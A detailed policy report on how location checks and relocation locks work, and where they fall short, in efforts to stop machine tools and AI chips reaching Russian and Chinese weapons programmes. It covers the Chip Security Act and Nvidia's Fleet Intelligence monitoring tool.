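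Russian plants have skilled help. *Western machinery at the heart of Russian arms producers like Kalashnikov* (Yurchenko, 2026) uses leaked papers from Galika-Service, the Russian arm of a Swiss machinery dealer. Between 2024 and late 2025, the firm had active maintenance and parts contracts worth nearly $3 million with 87 Russian companies, 51 of them in the defence sector. Kalashnikov was the largest customer, at nearly $800,000. Most of the machines came from Switzerland, Germany and Sweden. Yurchenko did not report that Galika had unlocked any of them, but a firm that can find spare parts around the world and repair precision machines without the maker's help could probably also move and recalibrate them.

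A government can also seize a supplier's local factory, as Russia did with DMG Mori's plant in Ulyanovsk. How much this helps with locked machines depends on where the unlock codes come from. If a computer in Japan or Germany generates them, the new managers cannot issue codes for machines that are already locked. DMG Mori says it cut its IT links to the plant long before the seizure. But with the factory and its engineers, the new managers can try to build machines without the lock.

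Finally, someone might tamper with the sensor or the software, or replace the machine's controller. There is very little public evidence of this beyond unsupported claims by forum users, and the investigations into Russian factories do not describe a case. Tampering may be rare, or plants may just have had easier options. It could also go unnoticed, since a technician who has bypassed a lock has no reason to advertise it and a factory video would not show it.

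### Tsugami's missing lathes

The clearest recent case of machines disappearing after their first sale involves the Japanese lathe maker Tsugami. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) cites a statement by Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, that METI investigated in 2025 after a warning from Ukraine and found that over 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30 of them to Russia.

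The missing machines may be a small part of the trade. Russian imports of Tsugami machines and parts rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, mostly through China, according to customs records in The Insider's *Yen don't stink*. Only four of the 206 shipments in 2024 were marked as used, so this was mostly not the second-hand trade that worried Mazak and DMG Mori. A relocation detector could still help with new machines if the maker issued the first unlock code only after checking the machine's location, because a trader could not then ship a working lathe straight to Russia.

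It is unclear whether the missing lathes had relocation detectors. METI told Tsugami to stop supporting machines already operating in Russia, on the grounds that nobody could disable them remotely. A relocation detector works without a remote signal, so the lathes could still have had one. But METI's instruction implies that the lathes were running, so either they had no detector, or someone had obtained an unlock code or bypassed the lock.

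The simplest explanation is that the machines had no relocation detectors. Tsugami mainly makes small lathes, and Japanese makers complained in their 2015 petition to METI that a detector cost too much for such machines. Tsugami also has a factory in China, and METI's conditions for exports from Japan would not normally apply to a lathe built and sold there.

StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025) describes an undercover approach that fits this explanation. Its journalists posed as managers of a Russian radar manufacturer and wrote to a Chinese distributor. The distributor first acknowledged that Tsugami equipment could not go to Russia, then talked about delivering it safely. Later it said that it could not supply Japanese-built machines after all, but could send any model from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary, and it no longer asked for details about the buyer. The Japanese-built machines were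 evidently harder to supply, but the distributor did not say why. The reason could have been a lock, but licences and signed assurances would explain it just as well.

Ukraine's government has recommended that machine-tool makers use GPS trackers and remote shutdown. The trackers would report a machine's location, which relocation detectors don't seem to do. An arms plant could defeat most such systems by keeping the machine offline, unless the machine needed regular permission to keep running. Haas's payment lock worked roughly that way, and it gave the company power over machines in Russia that nobody had moved.

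It is probably too late to add a lock to machines already in Russia. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, told Yurchenko that the EU should instead target the consumables that keep them working. In October 2026 Ukrainian intelligence gave similar advice when it published details of 30 more foreign machines used to make ballistic missiles and their components. According to h.ua's Ukrainian news summary, *ГУР оприлюднило дані про 30 одиниць іноземного обладнання на російських заводах ракет* (2026), the recommendations include site visits, checks on where machines are actually used, and controls on spare parts, software updates and servicing.

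One of those 30 machines is a five-axis machining centre from a Chinese maker, used by the Votkinsk plant, which makes Iskander-M ballistic missiles. StateWatch had written a year earlier that Chinese lathes were not good enough for the most precise work. That may still be true of some parts, but locks also can't stop a plant that can do the job with a Chinese machine, because it has no need to smuggle a Japanese one and find someone to unlock it.

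### Machine tools in China's nuclear weapons laboratory

The best-documented Chinese case is that of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which Nikkei investigated. DMG Mori responded to the investigation in 2023. The reporters spent about a year on the project and analysed more than 900 tender and contract documents that the academy had published since 2022, according to its Online Journalism Awards entry, *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China's nuclear program*. The documents contained the names of dozens of Western companies and products. Table.Media's *German machines in China's nuclear program* (2023) lists three German firms: DMG Mori, OPS-Ingersoll and Heidenhain.

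Nikkei also found state media footage of an academy technician operating an advanced machine from a Japanese maker, so that machine was not locked when it was filmed. The published summaries do not mention a relocation detector, and without knowing the machine's age and how it got there, it is impossible to tell whether a lock failed or never existed. Nikkei concluded that the trades appeared legal for the Western companies. The academy could apparently buy through domestic tenders, and a Chinese supplier that wins one may be several sales removed from the original exporter.

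### Cases where a lock worked

There is no published case of a relocation detector keeping a specific diverted machine out of a weapons programme. The closest evidence is a 2021 request from JMTBA and CISTEC to METI about machines that had locked after an unapproved move or sale. The associations had worked out which photographs an exporter should attach, which they would be unlikely to have done if such lockouts never happened. It seems safe to conclude that detectors do trip on machines that owners move without permission.

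But they gave no numbers, did not say who the owners were, and were asking for a concession. Most of the owners were probably ordinary firms that forgot a form they had signed years earlier or never received it from the previous owner. Stopping those machines helps the maker keep track of them, but it isn't evidence of how well a detector would work against a determined smuggler.

Breaches of assurances have continued. In March 2025 JMTBA's journal reported on an export-control course for beginners that included sessions on these breaches and on what each maker was doing to reduce them. By then Citizen and Mazak had been fitting detectors to every machine for about eighteen years. There might have been many more breaches without the locks, but no one has published a series of yearly figures that would test this.

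The Russian record is biased toward machines that the detector failed to stop. Ukrainian analysts look for machines in arms plants, often in videos that a plant made to show off its production. Those videos are unlikely to show a lathe that locked on arrival and is now out of use, or a machine that a broker declined to buy because it had a lock. The database therefore can't show how often the detector fails, however many machines it contains.

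Exporters already report broken assurances to METI, and makers know which of their machines have detectors. If METI published how many of the machines in those reports had locked, and how many of those later received an unlock code, outsiders could at least see what usually happens after an unauthorised move.

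## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over mandatory location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have ended up in forbidden countries. Unlike a relocation detector, these checks would leave a moved chip running and rely on somebody to notice and investigate.

### The evidence of smuggling

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch uses the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, as a unit of computing power, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

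The low end of that range is close to the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations point to. Everything above that is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Epoch put the documented amount at roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. On these figures, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

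CAIS Action Fund, the campaign group that supports the bill, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. That figure counts chips rather than H100-equivalents, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

Smuggling cases vary a lot in size. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions market stalls in Shenzhen that openly sold H100s, a fraud case against three men in Singapore, and a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China over three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000. Usually a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

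Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The remaining disagreement is about how much smuggling there is and whether location checks would reduce it.

### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga followed a week later with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored. The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or passed it to a new user in the same foreign country.

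The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer and looser version of the bill on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Either way, the bill seems to have met no opposition in the committee. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback, which may explain some of the loosening.

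In June 2026 Huizenga revised the text again so that the House could attach it to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). This version covers chips and computers in the export classifications for advanced computing, but only if the maker designs or markets them for data centres. It would therefore exclude powerful graphics cards for gamers, ordinary processors and most network switches.

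The amendment would let Commerce accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- **Inspections:** periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer was supposed to install the chips.
- **Attestations:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable.
- **Pings:** location checks through trusted servers, using software or firmware.
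- **Anything else** that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A US cloud company that ran its own data centre in Malaysia might only have to attest that its chips were still there, while an unknown reseller in the same city might have to accept pings. A company could attest only while it continuously controlled the chips, including their repair and disposal, so it couldn't keep vouching for old chips it had sold to a broker.

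The deadlines have become longer and the duties weaker since 2025:

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support them |
| Reports to BIS | Required within 180 days | Required by a rule due within one year | Optional part of a rule due within one year |
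| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory within two years of the study | Optional within two years of the study | Optional within two years of the study |

If Congress passed the June version in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by December 2027 and any stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rehman (2026) made the same calculation for the committee's version and urged Commerce to move faster than the law requires. Rehman, who has no legal training, assumed that pressure from the chip industry had lengthened the deadlines.

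Rehman also objected to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to fill the racks or move evidence elsewhere for the day. The worry is reasonable, but "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them when it writes the rule.

The reporting duty has also changed. Under the Senate bill, a licence holder would have to tell BIS about "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The committee's version would require a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair it, so a chip that stopped responding would eventually have to be reported. That closes a loophole, because a smuggler's first step would be to unplug the chip, but it would also produce false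 alarms. If a million chips were under the rule and 1 percent were offline for repairs or in storage, companies would have to explain 10,000 chips. The June amendment has the same wording but says only that the rule "may include" the duty, so Commerce could leave it out.

CAIS Action Fund says the data would stay with companies unless they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This matches the Senate bill's reporting duty but omits a power in both that bill and the June amendment. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could require companies to supply the information. Commerce would not have to create such a record, but Rehman thinks it should.

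### Would a chip ever have to switch itself off?

The Chip Security Act includes a requirement to track chips, but no version of the bill appears to require anyone to disable them. Before the bill was introduced, Foster, a House sponsor and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he was planning rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting up.

The Senate bill told Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate. Commerce could therefore have decided, without another vote in Congress, to require that smuggled chips shut down. The June amendment drops that item from the study and makes any stronger mechanism optional.

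The bill also has a clause on kill switches, which turn a chip off remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under this clause, nothing in the section may "be construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability or functionality. A relocation detector for chips would be such a mechanism, so the bill would not require one.

The clause limits what the law orders Commerce to do. It doesn't ban kill switches, and another clause preserves whatever powers Commerce has under other laws. A court might still read the first clause as a sign that Congress didn't want kill switches, but the text doesn't guarantee buyers that their chips could never be turned off. CAIS Action Fund quotes a similar clause and concludes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which is too strong.

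### How a ping limits a chip's distance

GPS signals are weak indoors and easy to fake, which is a problem in data centres too, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Ping-based location verification uses the internet connection instead:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the maker built into it, and sends back the result.
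3. The server checks the signature, so that it knows which chip replied, and measures how long the round trip took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time between a server and a chip limits how far apart they can be. A 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, buys some chips, and a landmark server across the strait in Singapore times their replies. A chip that replies in 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as hard to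 fake.

Real connections are slower than this ideal because cables don't run in straight lines, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius, so the check may be unable to rule out that a nearby chip is in another country. An operator can ping several times and keep the fastest reply, or use several servers and see where their circles overlap. CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres), but that would require a round trip of about 0.8 milliseconds, and therefore a server very near the data centre.

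The 200-kilometre figure can also slightly understate how far away a chip might be, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A well-funded cheat with a microwave link could be up to 1,500 kilometres away and still return a reply in 10 milliseconds. This would rarely be worth the trouble, but a careful regulator would allow for it near a border.

### What a ping cannot show

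A fast reply shows that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply can have causes other than distance. If the Johor chip's replies start to take 30 milliseconds, the chip may have been moved to Shenzhen, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider. If the replies stop, the chip may be in China, in storage or broken. In either case, somebody has to ask the owner or check in person to find out.

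Location is harder to verify near a border. A server in Hanoi would be about 320 kilometres from the Chinese city of Nanning, so it could rule out Nanning only if a chip replied over fibre in less than about 3.2 milliseconds. A data centre in northern Vietnam with an ordinary connection might fail that test even if its chips had never moved. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* said that a chip could use authenticated pings to determine "to a limited degree" that it was in North America rather than north-east Asia.

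Pings also depend on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key could install it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would answer pings correctly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Extracting keys from well-designed chips should be difficult and expensive, especially from thousands of them, but regulators would have to keep testing whether it still was.

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a chip's location means little without context, because chips sit inside servers in data centres that may have several layers of operators. A Chinese company could rent chips in Johor over the internet, and those chips would still pass every location check. The article also argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale, but that objection applies less well to this bill, which accepts periodic checks.

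The bill applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad after the rule takes effect. It could do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, because their owners would be unlikely to install an update that reported them. The June amendment would also exempt chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy an unchecked chip there and take it abroad unless the maker had put the same software on every chip it sold. Citizen and Mazak avoided a similar problem by also fitting detectors to machines sold to domestic customers.

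### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen published in September 2026, is the most thorough public comparison of ways to check a chip's location. It comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, and compares the methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

They judged pings and physical inspections the most feasible methods. They also judged pings more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, mail-in inspections and video inspections. A cheat could stage a video, just as they could stage the photographs in Haas's phone check, but a chip's signed reply is harder to fake.

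CSET recommends a single ping system, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results. Pings are cheaper than inspections and scale better, because pinging another thousand chips costs almost nothing, while an inspector may need a day and a flight to visit one data centre. But an inspector can open a server and count the chips inside, so a visit is the better way to check a suspicious result.

CSET concludes that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic, estimating that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That figure is hard to reconcile with another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Those servers alone would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Renting existing cloud servers might reduce this cost; a demonstration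 on H100s used Google's cloud. Even the highest figure is tiny compared with the billions of dollars of chips that smugglers are thought to move each year, but it excludes inspections and the staff needed to follow up on missing replies.

CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also argues that the checks have serious shortcomings that reduce their net value, and that these had received too little attention. CSET's endorsement is more cautious than that of the bill's supporters, and it seems about right. Even an imperfect check could have exposed a shell company in Malaysia whose chips all stopped replying a month after delivery, but the company might have disappeared by then.

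CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and for checking that it is there, however many times it is resold. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each seller had to track its own customers instead, tracking would fail at the first reseller that lied or closed.

CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer profits from sales and has little reason to look for smugglers among its customers. CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Having BIS run the servers would also avoid this conflict, but foreign customers would probably object more to a US agency pinging their data centres than to an independent operator doing so. A third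 party would still hold records of where much of the world's AI computing power is located, which would make it an attractive target for hackers.

CSET wants regulators to let companies choose their own methods at first and then, after a testing period, either require the best ones or continue to let companies choose. The June amendment to the bill would allow this approach, but it leaves Commerce to decide who reports and who runs the servers.

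### "Potentially infeasible"

The chip industry has opposed the bill since July 2025, when the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA, to which Nvidia belongs, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

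Foster heard something different from Nvidia in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, when Nvidia's representatives discussed the technical questions with him, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

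Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it can work, and his is the only account of these conversations. But his account fits other evidence. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and researchers have run prototypes on H100s. Nvidia has also released software, Fleet Intelligence, that can show a customer which country its chips are in. It would be surprising if Nvidia's engineers thought a ping was impossible.

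The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because the SIA speaks for many chip companies and objected to a mandate for the whole industry. Nvidia may be able to ping its own chips even if a smaller designer can't, or if nobody has yet shown that the method works across thousands of data centres with different networks. The trade groups wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a global system without deploying one. A trial in two or three countries with a lot of smuggling would be a sensible compromise, and the June amendment's regional flexibility would allow it.

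Some of the industry's more specific objections are weaker now that the bill's text has changed. Critics of the 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. The deadline is now a year, and the amendment would not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. James Petrie, a security researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that the necessary key was already in Nvidia's processors. The trade groups also noted that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no outside connection to carry a ping. Those sites could use inspections or attestations.

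The argument about sales is harder to settle because neither side will have sales data to support its position until a rule exists. Trade groups say that foreign customers may distrust chips with tracking and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters reply that verification would let the United States export more chips to countries it now restricts for fear of smuggling. The June amendment calls for Commerce to recommend relaxing those restrictions, much as METI eased licensing for machine tools with detectors, but doesn't guarantee that they will be relaxed. It also allows a waiver if the checks unduly burden US competitiveness and a significant number of foreign chips fall outside the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and supporting figures.

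### The defence bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga drafted an amendment to add it to the NDAA in August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025).

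Lawmakers tried again in the summer of 2026, this time with three chip measures together. Beijing objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but it is unclear whether the bill included Huizenga's June amendment. In November, the Chip Security Act was still only being considered for the Senate's version of the bill.

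The main obstacle in the Senate seems to have been removed on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for the measures for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, states that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three measures to the defense bill. One of the other two measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, which location checks would miss. The other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

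As of 4 December, negotiators were expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. A late change is possible, because Nvidia lobbied successfully in 2025 to remove another chip measure from that year's defence bill. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests companies will still have alternatives to pings. It is unclear from this description whether reports to BIS will be mandatory.

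Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose a stricter bill, which would require licences for operating advanced chips and a check before a chip could connect. This would revive the part of his original plan that the Chip Security Act left out. If an owner's licence failed the check, the chip would sit idle, much like a machine tool whose owner is waiting for an unlock code.

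## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, from optional tool to condition of sale

On 30 November 2026, while Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool. A neocloud is a company that buys AI chips and rents them out over the internet. Nvidia said the tool let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits and already covered more than 100,000 chips. A year earlier, Nvidia had introduced it as optional software for keeping data centres running smoothly.

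### From dashboard to requirement

In its first announcement, in December 2025, Nvidia described an "opt-in, customer-installed" service with a dashboard where operators could watch power use, find overheating chips and catch failing parts early. It did not mention smuggling. Nvidia had also invited early users to try what seems to be the same product under the name Nvidia GPU Health.

Reuters had revealed the location feature the day before. Its report, published in The Star as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), described software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately for months. As an optional tool, it could do little about smuggling, because a smuggler would not install it.

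Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported. It first attached a condition in Southeast Asia. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers there now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The 30 November announcement extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States, whether or not they wanted partner status.

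Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify in the Senate three days later, which gave the company an obvious reason to announce something. It has not published the terms. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) calls the tool a condition of buying, but notes that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for refusing. It is also unclear whether the requirement covers chips that a neocloud already owns, or whether a US company's data centre in Malaysia counts as "non-US".

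Nvidia would most likely penalize a company that refused the requirement by no longer selling to it. This would be serious for a neocloud that needs the newest chips every year to keep its customers. But a shell company that wants only one delivery could avoid the requirement by claiming not to be a neocloud.

### The agent and the integrity check

Fleet Intelligence works through an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each of the customer's servers. Nvidia describes the process in the post that accompanied the general release:

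1. The operator installs the agent and enrols the server with Nvidia's cloud service.
2. The agent reads data from the chips and the server and keeps sending it to Nvidia.
3. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The chip signs them with credentials that trace back to Nvidia.
4. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail.
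5. The operator sees the result on the dashboard and can download it in a report.

Engineers call steps 3 and 4 together attestation. A pass is good evidence that the chip is a real Nvidia product and that nobody has altered its firmware. An ordinary computer that falsely reports having the chip should fail.

Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool monitors older chips, including the H100, without the signed check, so the dashboard shows whatever serial number the agent found on the operator's computer. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under a licence that lets anyone change it. Customers can therefore inspect what it collects, but a dishonest operator could rewrite it to keep reporting chips that had left the building. The limit may come from Nvidia's software rather than the chips, since researchers have run signed location checks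 on H100s.

An operator can also turn the agent off. Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent's manual, describes one command that stops the agent and another that removes the server from the service. Suppose a neocloud in Johor enrols 1,000 chips and then secretly sells 200 of them to a broker. With eight chips to a server, it would remove 25 servers from the service and ship them. Nvidia could see that 25 servers had stopped reporting, but its manual lists taking a machine out of use as a normal reason for removing it, so somebody would have to ask where the servers went. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

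### How the tool estimates location

Nvidia has published very little about how it locates a chip. An Nvidia official told Reuters in 2025 that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, which sounds like ping-based location verification. The official said the result would be about as good as what other internet services provide.

However, Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists what the agent collects, includes neither a location nor a delay. The closest entry is the server's public internet address. Nvidia's servers could time the replies themselves, without the agent collecting anything extra. Or Nvidia could look up the address in a database, as many websites do to guess a visitor's country.

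The choice matters because an internet address is much easier to fake. An operator in Shenzhen could send its traffic through a rented server in Johor, and Nvidia would see a Malaysian address. The agent supports proxies, which relay traffic this way, because many honest data centres use them behind their firewalls. A timing check would be harder to fool, since the detour between Shenzhen and Johor would add at least 26 milliseconds to the response time.

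The agent already has some of what a secure ping needs. After enrolment, it stores an address for getting a "nonce", a single-use random number from a server, and the newer chips can sign data. But the daily integrity check would probably be a poor way to measure distance, because the chip has to produce its measurements before it replies. If that took 50 milliseconds, the reply would show only that the chip was within 5,000 kilometres, a circle that could include both Johor and Shenzhen. Nvidia would need a faster signed reply for timing. If it timed the host server's replies instead, it would learn where that server was, but not necessarily where the chip was.

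A third kind of location data comes from the operator. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia describes as machines in the same physical or cloud location. The operator can type the zone's name when enrolling a server, so a zone called "Johor" is no evidence that the server is in Johor.

CSET estimates that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which cites a Tech Times article. Parts of Johor are closer than that to Singapore, so the tool might not detect a neocloud moving its chips across the strait. According to the same article, a well-resourced adversary could also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

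Since version 1.5, operators have been able to request an inventory report for an audit as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. With the signature, BIS could be confident that the operator hadn't edited the report afterwards, but it wouldn't show that the data was accurate. If an altered agent sent a false serial number, that number would appear in a properly signed PDF.

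### What leaves the data centre

Nvidia divides the data into facts about the machine, which the agent sends once and again when they change, and telemetry, which it sends repeatedly. The main fields are as follows ("GPU", for graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI):

| Group | What the agent collects | When |
|---|---|---|
| Machine identity | Unique IDs for the server, hostname, time of last boot | Once, or on change |
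| GPU identity | Product name, maker, generation, memory size, unique ID, serial number, board and bus numbers, firmware version | Once, or on change |
| Other hardware | Processor maker, model and number of cores; total memory | Once, or on change |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, GPU driver, CUDA (Nvidia's programming platform), container software and the agent | Once, or on change |
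| Network | Public and private internet addresses; name, address and hardware ID of each network interface | Once, or on change |
| Storage | Each disk's name, type, maker, model, serial number, size and used space; partition IDs | Once, or on change |
| Physical state | Clock speeds, temperatures, power use, total energy, power limits, slowdowns from heat or lack of power | Repeatedly |
| Faults | Memory errors and repairs, driver and hardware faults, errors on the links between chips | Repeatedly |
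| Activity | How busy the GPU, its memory and its video units are; how busy its arithmetic units are at each level of precision | Repeatedly |
| Traffic | Bytes sent and received between GPUs, and between each GPU and the rest of the server | Repeatedly |

None of these fields contains a customer's prompts, training data or model, but the activity and traffic figures can suggest what kind of work a chip is doing. Nvidia says it records integer arithmetic because this helps in tuning "quantized inference", which means running a finished model at reduced precision to save money. It records half-precision arithmetic for both training and inference, and high-precision arithmetic mainly for scientific computing.

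Suppose 2,000 chips in one data centre run half-precision arithmetic at nearly full capacity for six weeks, with constant heavy traffic between them. That is probably a training run, and Nvidia could make a decent estimate of its size from the chip model and the number of hours. If the activity instead rises every morning and falls at night, the chips are more likely to be answering users' questions. Nvidia has not described using the data this way.

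Several parties can read the data. The operator sees it on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts, and since version 1.6 can also get all of it through a programming interface. Companies that rent chips can use the service too, and their cloud provider can set up its own alerts for the rented machines. Nvidia stores and analyses the data on its servers. It also collects anonymous fault data from all its users, and wants to use it to predict failures.

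BIS's access to the data is less clear. Nvidia's announcement describes customers using the tool "for BIS audits", which suggests the customer hands over the report. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say whether it would share data with BIS in other circumstances. Nvidia is a US company, so a foreign neocloud should probably assume that US authorities could get Nvidia's records with a legal order.

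### Can Nvidia switch a chip off?

Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that its GPUs had no feature that would let the company or anyone else disable them remotely. "There is no kill switch," it said. The agent also doesn't change the server's settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* observed that Nvidia could therefore find a smuggled chip in China and be unable to disable it, although the data might help the company work out how the chip got there.

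Customers can check part of this by reading the agent's code. The rest is harder to check, because a kill switch could be in the chip's firmware, and the agent's code doesn't show what is in the firmware. But Nvidia would be taking a huge commercial risk if it lied about this to customers who spend billions on its chips, and there is no public evidence that it has.

Nvidia also argues that nobody should add such a switch. In August 2025, when some US policymakers were suggesting one, the company replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way around a product's security. Nvidia objected mainly that hackers could find and exploit either one, and it wrote that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

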